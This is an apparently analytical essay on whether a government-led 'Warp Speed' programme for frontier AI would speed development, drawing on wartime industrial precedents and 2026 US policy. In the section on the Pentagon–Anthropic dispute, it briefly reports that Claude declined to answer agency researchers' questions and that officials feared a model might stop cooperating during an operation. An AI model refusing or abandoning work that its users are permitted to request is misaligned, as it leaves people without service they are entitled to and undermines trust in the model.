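In AI, private companies already supply the expensive features of the Warp Speed model. The missing features are mostly things only a government can do, such as speeding up grid connections and getting its own agencies to agree. These would cost much less than vaccine contracts, but they are politically harder, because someone has to take authority away from existing agencies, and states control many of the permits.

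### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. He told the Energy Department to build a shared platform that combines its laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, and to use it to train AI models for science. The department had 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one research problem.

Riddle's *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* describes a $5 billion programme, which is modest by the standards of frontier AI. That is a little over a quarter of the figure usually given for Warp Speed, and about what the four big cloud companies spent every two days in the summer of 2026. Mother Jones reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Palantir and Amazon have pledged at least $2.4 billion, but it isn't clear whether the $5 billion includes those pledges.

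The mission has funded nearly 300 research projects, in fields from biotechnology to nuclear energy. Farren Isaacs, a genome engineer at Yale, received money to develop AI that designs synthetic genomes. He applied after learning in January that the federal programme behind an earlier grant was ending. The administration has cancelled or frozen thousands of other grants, so some of the new money probably replaces earlier federal funding. A fair estimate of how much the mission speeds up science would count only the additional funding.

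The programme is barely a year old and, unsurprisingly, its results so far are mainly funded projects, pledges and agreements, including one in August between the Energy Department's science office and the government's standards institute.

The mission's projects use AI to do science and have little to do with making frontier models arrive sooner. They could help indirectly if they led to better chips or cheaper nuclear power, but the benefits would probably take many years to reach data centres.

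### Federal sites and permits

Federal land and permits are closer to what the AI companies need. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites for AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. According to the Cairo Review, the companies still need government support for power and permitting, among other things. A federal site can avoid some local planning disputes and may already have security fences and large power lines, but it still needs electricity and equipment that other customers are also waiting for. Changing the rules on grid connections would help more companies, because most data centres are on private land.

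### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is the body that looks most like Warp Speed's leadership. Clayton chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and members including Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

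The Force has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. At its first meeting, in mid-October, members adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cyber attacks on infrastructure, biological threats, and control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton said the Force had agreed on how to make sure the companies carry out the Accord.

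Speed is part of the Force's purpose. Townhall (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that "The risk of not being first is high", and the report will also cover the harm that excessive regulation could do. But the Force's first tasks all concern risk, and Trump's announcement didn't mention a budget. Slaoui and Perna had billions of dollars and a deadline for delivering a product, whereas Clayton has to write a report while running the intelligence agencies.

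The government's current efforts are therefore a long way from a Warp Speed for frontier AI. The Genesis Mission has money and projects, but it is aimed at science. The Force can bring agencies together but has so far only studied and advised. The government's most visible effect on frontier models in 2026 was holding two of them back for two or three weeks each. Its work on permits may have brought some data centres forward, but nobody has measured by how much.

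Politics could soon change this. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and two days later the Justice Department announced its own task force to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters, according to Novak in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. The new Congress convenes in January, a few weeks before Clayton's report is due. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has complained that the Force lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

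OpenAI has asked for mandatory testing by CAISI before the most powerful models are released, and Anthropic wants the government to have legal power to block unsafe ones. If Congress agreed, AI would have something like an FDA for the first time. A future Warp Speed could then save time in the way the vaccine programme hoped to, by giving the regulator more staff, having it publish standards early and letting it review models while companies are still training them. Congress could also avoid most of the delay by building those features in from the start.

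## Whether firms move faster under their own control or the state's

A Warp Speed programme for frontier AI would leave the companies in control, and its advocates think that would make it fast. They can't test this on AI, because no government has a publicly known frontier AI project. But the United States has combined state and private control in several ways on other urgent problems, and some of the fastest projects involved state ownership.

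| Programme | Who owned the plants | Who ran them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | The federal government | Mostly companies and universities | A bomb test 35 months after the Army set up its project |
| Synthetic rubber, 1942–45 | The federal government | Rubber, oil and chemical companies | 3,721 tons in 1942, 756,042 tons in 1945 |
| Penicillin, 1941–45 | Mostly the drug companies | The drug companies | 21 billion units in 1943, about 6.8 trillion in 1945 |
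| Nuclear technology, 1946–54 | The federal government, by law | Mostly companies and universities | Fast progress on weapons and submarines, no commercial power station |

The second and third columns often differ, because owning a plant and running it are separate choices. Americans call the mixture "government-owned, contractor-operated".

### The Manhattan Project and the wartime research contracts

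The government owned everything at the Hanford plutonium works, but it needed the engineering habits of DuPont, which built and ran the works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The first large reactor there started in September 1944, about a year after work on it began. Physicists had designed it for 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont's engineers, who liked a margin for error, insisted on room for about 500 more. Hours after the reactor reached power, it shut down because a by-product, xenon, was absorbing the neutrons it needed. Loading the extra tubes solved the problem, whereas a redesign could have taken months.

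Research on the atomic bomb also began under contract. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, describe the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organized civilian science for the war. At their first meeting, in July 1940, its founders decided to pay universities and companies for research instead of doing it themselves, a radical step at the time. They began with eight committee members and signed over 200 contracts within a year. In total, the agency spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts. About 100 of these were for research on atomic fission, which the Army took over in 1943.

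Contracting out let the agency use existing laboratories. The agency often let companies keep the patents on their inventions in return for a free licence for military use. This is close to Warp Speed's approach, and Gross and Sampat think the research agency is in some cases a better model than the Manhattan Project. They also warn that much of its history comes from people who ran it, and that American research is far more developed today than it was in 1940. That development makes the case for working through companies even stronger now, because the skills are already there.

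### Synthetic rubber and penicillin

By early 1942 Japan had cut off 97% of America's natural rubber. On 26 March 1942 the government and the industry agreed on a common recipe for synthetic rubber, according to the Library of Congress's *Technical Reports and Standards*. The four big tyre companies then designed, built and ran government-owned factories at their own sites. At Institute, West Virginia, the first unit making butadiene, the main ingredient, was working in January 1943, less than ten months after construction began.

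PSLC, a polymer science teaching site, lists output of the main type of synthetic rubber as 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945. Output grew 180-fold from 1942 to 1944, though the increase looks so large partly because production started from almost nothing.

In *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, Field (2026) thinks the US synthetic rubber programme has a better reputation than it deserves. By November 1940, Standard Oil's plan for a synthetic rubber industry was moving forward. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agency, cancelled it in February 1941 because he didn't want to waste money on "expensive plants". The country therefore lost most of a year before Pearl Harbor and the fall of Singapore forced the government to act. Almost every product made with synthetic rubber also needed some natural rubber, which the country nearly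 ran out of in 1944.

Field calculates that stockpiling enough natural rubber to replace the programme's entire output would have cost about $780 million, including storage. The 51 synthetic plants cost about $700 million to build and another $1.5 billion or so to run. Some accounts count only construction and put the programme's cost at a third of the Manhattan Project's, while others include running costs and put the two at the same level.

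State ownership is hard to credit or blame for any of this, because the government was very slow to decide and then quick to build, and performance varied a great deal among plants with the same owner. Conversable Economist's *when rubber was the critical imported good* (2026), quoting Field, says the three big plants that made butadiene from alcohol all opened in 1943 and produced far more than their rated capacity. The oil companies preferred petroleum, but the three largest of the five plants that used it didn't start until 1944 and consistently fell short of their rated capacity.

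Penicillin is the best wartime case for private control. The companies mostly built their own factories, with help from tax breaks. Pfizer, which would turn down Warp Speed's development money in 2020, converted an old ice factory in Brooklyn and was making penicillin there in deep tanks by March 1944. Government scientists in Peoria, Illinois, found better ways to grow the mould, and officials shared research among companies, decided who got scarce equipment and bought most of the penicillin. American output rose more than 300-fold between 1943 and 1945.

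The privately owned penicillin industry and the state-owned synthetic rubber industry both grew a few hundred-fold in about two years. Penicillin grew more, but its companies were adapting fermentation skills they already had, while the rubber industry needed a chemical supply chain that barely existed. The comparison is too rough to show which kind of ownership was faster.

Expected postwar demand may explain why the government owned the synthetic rubber plants but not the penicillin plants. Cheap natural rubber was widely expected to return after the war, which could have made a private synthetic plant worthless. Drug companies could expect civilians to want penicillin in peacetime. Frontier AI is more like penicillin in this respect, since customers already pay for it.

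### The nuclear monopoly

From January 1947 the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the only legal owner of fissile material and of the plants that made it. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ran the system, mostly through contractors. The government already owned the Hanford plant in 1946, so when DuPont left that year, General Electric could take over.

The government's nuclear monopoly moved quickly on projects the government considered urgent. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, and the first full test came in November 1952. Congress authorized the first nuclear submarine in 1951, and it sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. Westinghouse developed its reactor for the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission.

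Civilian nuclear power developed more slowly. An experimental reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs in December 1951, but the first full-scale American nuclear power station didn't open until December 1957. In 1954, Congress had allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, partly because supporters of the change thought the government's monopoly was holding the industry back.

They may have been right, but the foreign comparison doesn't support their view. The Soviet Union connected a small state-owned reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger state-owned station in 1956. American companies also hesitated after 1954, and Congress had to limit their liability for accidents in 1957 before they would invest on a large scale. Cheap coal and the priority the United States gave to weapons probably explain as much of the American delay as ownership does.

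The nuclear case is therefore better evidence of which uses a state will prioritize than of how fast it will develop them. A state that owns a technology can put its best people on the uses it cares about, while other uses wait. A state-owned AI project would probably be quick to produce models for codebreaking and weapons design, but could easily neglect the business software whose revenue currently pays for the chips.

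### Why AI may be harder for a state to run

Rubber and plutonium plants made the same product for years. The tyre companies agreed on one recipe in 1942, and that September the Rubber Survey Committee, which President Roosevelt had appointed, recommended "no further substitutions in the plans". Freezing the plans let builders finish, but it also has a drawback. PSLC reports that some people consider the rubber research programme a failure because competing companies would have developed more.

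An AI company can't freeze its design, because a model starts to look old within months. State ownership therefore seems best suited to parts of the industry such as data centres and power stations, where the main task, as with rubber factories, is to build a known design quickly. It suits research on the next model much less well.

Staff are also freer to leave than they were during the war. Gross and Sampat mention that the wartime agency had an office to arrange draft deferments for its researchers and its contractors' staff. A young physicist who quit could have ended up in the infantry. AI researchers who dislike a state takeover can join a rival, start a company or move abroad. Buying the company would make leaving easier, because it would replace shares that reward researchers for staying with cash they could take with them.

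The government could hire a contractor that paid market salaries, as it did for Los Alamos through the University of California. That would address pay, but employees would still have to agree to do the work. More than 1,000 AI company employees signed the summer's letter on pacing, and it is unclear whether they would be more willing to work for the state. Some might trust it more than their chief executives, while others would refuse to join anything that looked like an arms race.

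An essay in the Cairo Review similarly argues that a nationalized Chinese laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to the state's computing power. China could nationalize its AI companies far more easily than the United States could, but its policy documents instead emphasize better pay, freedom to move between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. This restraint is some evidence that the danger is real, though Beijing may also hold back because it already gets most of what it wants through other means.

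### The cost of changing owners

The wartime agencies mostly built new plants, so they didn't have to disrupt companies that were already doing the work. A takeover of an AI company would. Suppose the company stops making progress for *d* months while ownership changes, then moves faster than before by a fraction *g*. It catches up with where it would have been after *T* months, where:

T = d × (1 + g) ÷ g

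If a state takeover halted progress for six months and then made it 25% faster, it would take 30 months to catch up with where the firms would have been. If the government expects AGI in 18 months, progress after the disruption would have to be 50% faster to catch up by then, or 20% faster if the disruption lasted only three months. Nobody knows the true values, but whatever they are, a takeover makes less sense the sooner its supporters expect AGI.

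Six months may be too short to settle the legal questions alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than eight weeks later because Congress hadn't given him that power. Taking over an AI company would probably require an act of Congress, and the Constitution would require fair payment to shareholders, which could be around $2 trillion for Anthropic. The Cairo Review also expects slow disputes over patents, pay, liability and competition law.

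A government that built its own data centres and hired a company to run them would avoid most of those drawbacks, because they come from a takeover rather than from state ownership itself.

### Fear of seizure

Companies can slow down if investors think the government might take them over, even if it never does. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that AI companies may be more exposed to this risk than defence contractors, because they could make enormous profits while employing few people, and the public could blame them for lost jobs. Defence contractors also protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts, which AI companies can't do as easily.

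Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI with shareholders from all over the world, including rival countries. The government would regulate them and could stop unsafe products or pause development, but it would promise not to nationalize them, impose punitive taxes or force out foreign investors. He thinks wide ownership would make the promise more believable, since influential people everywhere would have money at stake.

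Bostrom lists further protections, including friendly statements, treaties and data centres spread across several countries. The most unusual is a remote switch. A group of countries would each hold a key, and American data centres would stop working unless enough of those countries kept sending a signal. Washington seems very unlikely to agree to that. Its security agencies also seem very unlikely to accept valuable models in many foreign buildings, though Bostrom would spread the data centres only as far as security allows.

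A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much fear of seizure could add to borrowing costs. Investors accepted 8.5% on the part of Anthropic's debt that no supplier guaranteed. If they came to believe there was a 5% chance each year of a seizure that paid them nothing, they would need 1.085 ÷ 0.95 − 1, or about 14.2%, to expect the same return. They would need about 11.3% if they expected to recover half of what they were owed, and still 8.5% if they expected to recover all of it. The damage therefore depends at least as much on whether investors expect fair payment as on whether they expect a takeover.

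Investors don't seem very frightened now. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, while it was fighting the Pentagon in court and after the president talked about public stakes in AI companies. Bostrom's argument is a good reason not to threaten the companies, but so far it doesn't explain any delay.

Bostrom doubts that an international project could match the "breakneck development speed" of a company, but he puts a national Manhattan-style project in the same fast category as a company. His case against the national project rests mainly on fairness, concentration of power and the public money it would need, rather than on speed.

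### When a company refuses

The main drawback for the state of leaving companies in control is that they can refuse its requests, as the Pentagon learned from Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude models were already running on classified military systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

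On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The label, which usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, let the Pentagon stop using Anthropic's products and tell its contractors not to use them in military work. Anthropic challenged each decision in a different court.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco rejected the first designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says she found that it went beyond the law and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements.

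On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other action, which excluded Anthropic from the Department of War's supply chain under a law called FASCSA. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the first law is about an "adversary" compromising a system, while FASCSA covers "any person" who might do so. The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic had bad intentions, though the dissenting judge thought FASCSA required that too.

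Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), another law firm's account, describes two incidents the majority relied on. In one, Claude declined to answer researchers' questions at an agency. In the other, Anthropic said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Hegseth's department said lives could be lost if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after handing it over.

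On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse still thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the president in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The exclusion remains in force unless a court rules otherwise.

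The Pentagon and Anthropic have not fully cut ties. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats CNBC reporting that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has engineers working inside the National Security Agency. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the military wasn't using Claude for "war activities", and complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

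The dispute was about how the military could use a finished model, so it is little evidence of how quickly companies develop the next one. It does show that the government's spending gives it little influence over AI companies. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet it still had the largest stock market listing in history. Washington controls defence contractors partly because it is their main customer, as Bostrom notes, but it is a minor customer of the AI companies.

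A government that wanted a Warp Speed for AI would face the same problem if a leading company disliked the terms. With several developers, it could go to another one, and the Pentagon had also signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. A single merged private project would be riskier, because one refusal would leave the government with nobody else to ask. People who want to pool the companies for speed therefore have a stronger reason than most to want state control as well.

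Ownership would let the state overrule management, but it wouldn't make the staff build something they objected to, and the researchers who objected most strongly would be among those the state most needed to keep.

### Shares and other forms of control

The government could instead buy part of a company. In August 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for roughly 10% of Intel, but the money came entirely from grants and awards Intel already expected, so the stake added very little to what Intel could spend. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factories. These terms give it some influence over whether Intel keeps control of its factories, but hardly any over other decisions.

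President Trump raised the idea of public stakes in the leading AI companies in June 2026, and Altman has discussed a 5% stake in OpenAI. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake is worth $62.5 billion. If the government bought new shares at that price, the money would cover almost six quarters of OpenAI's losses at the recent rate. If OpenAI gave the shares away, or the government bought them from existing investors, the company would have no extra money to spend on computing. A public stake could therefore speed up OpenAI's work only if the government bought new shares that private investors weren't willing to buy.

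A stake would also give officials a financial reason to let the company move quickly, including when their own safety testers wanted a delay.

Soft nationalization would give the state control without any shares. The Cairo Review expects it to happen in stages in the United States:

1. Officials gain visibility, through tests and reports on large training runs.
2. They gain a say over some training and over who can use the most dangerous models.
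3. Government work moves into the companies, with classified projects, secure sites and priority access to chips and power.

The essay predicts a formal takeover only if these measures fail or a crisis strikes. It predicts that the companies will come to resemble defence contractors, privately owned but subject to security clearances, export rules and, as Bostrom describes, government staff who monitor production on site. The legal threat also matters. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the September ruling could let agencies exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

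I think this describes 2026 better than either a Warp Speed programme or nationalization, but it has mostly slowed companies down. The government delayed releases, switched off Fable 5 for 18 days and excluded a supplier, without giving any company more chips. Only the third stage would bring the priority for hardware and power that supporters of a central project want. If the process stops at the second stage, companies will have the delays of state control and few of its benefits.

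### What would settle the question

The historical cases can't settle it because nobody ran the same project under both kinds of ownership. Some smaller comparisons are possible now.

- **Building.** The Energy Department is offering four of its sites for data centres. Comparing the time from contract to full power there with private projects begun in the same year would show whether federal land saves time, if the projects are of similar size.
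- **Changing owners.** Elon Musk has moved xAI into SpaceX. If its releases slowed and its researchers left in the following year, that would suggest a state takeover would cost at least as much time, since this was a change its controlling owner wanted.
- **Investors' fears.** Anthropic's share price will now react to news about nationalization. Economists used the same method to value vaccine progress in 2020. A sharp fall on the day that Congress took up a serious bill would support Bostrom, and so would a jump in borrowing costs.
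- **Staff.** Resignations after a company accepted much tighter state control would be better evidence than surveys, because people often say they would quit and then don't.

It is harder to test whether a state-run laboratory would improve its models faster, because one would have to exist first. Even then, if a government project had five times as much computing power as Anthropic and produced a better model, the extra chips might explain the whole difference. A fair test would compare how much each laboratory improved its models for a given amount of computing over at least two or three generations, and by then the government would already have made its choice.
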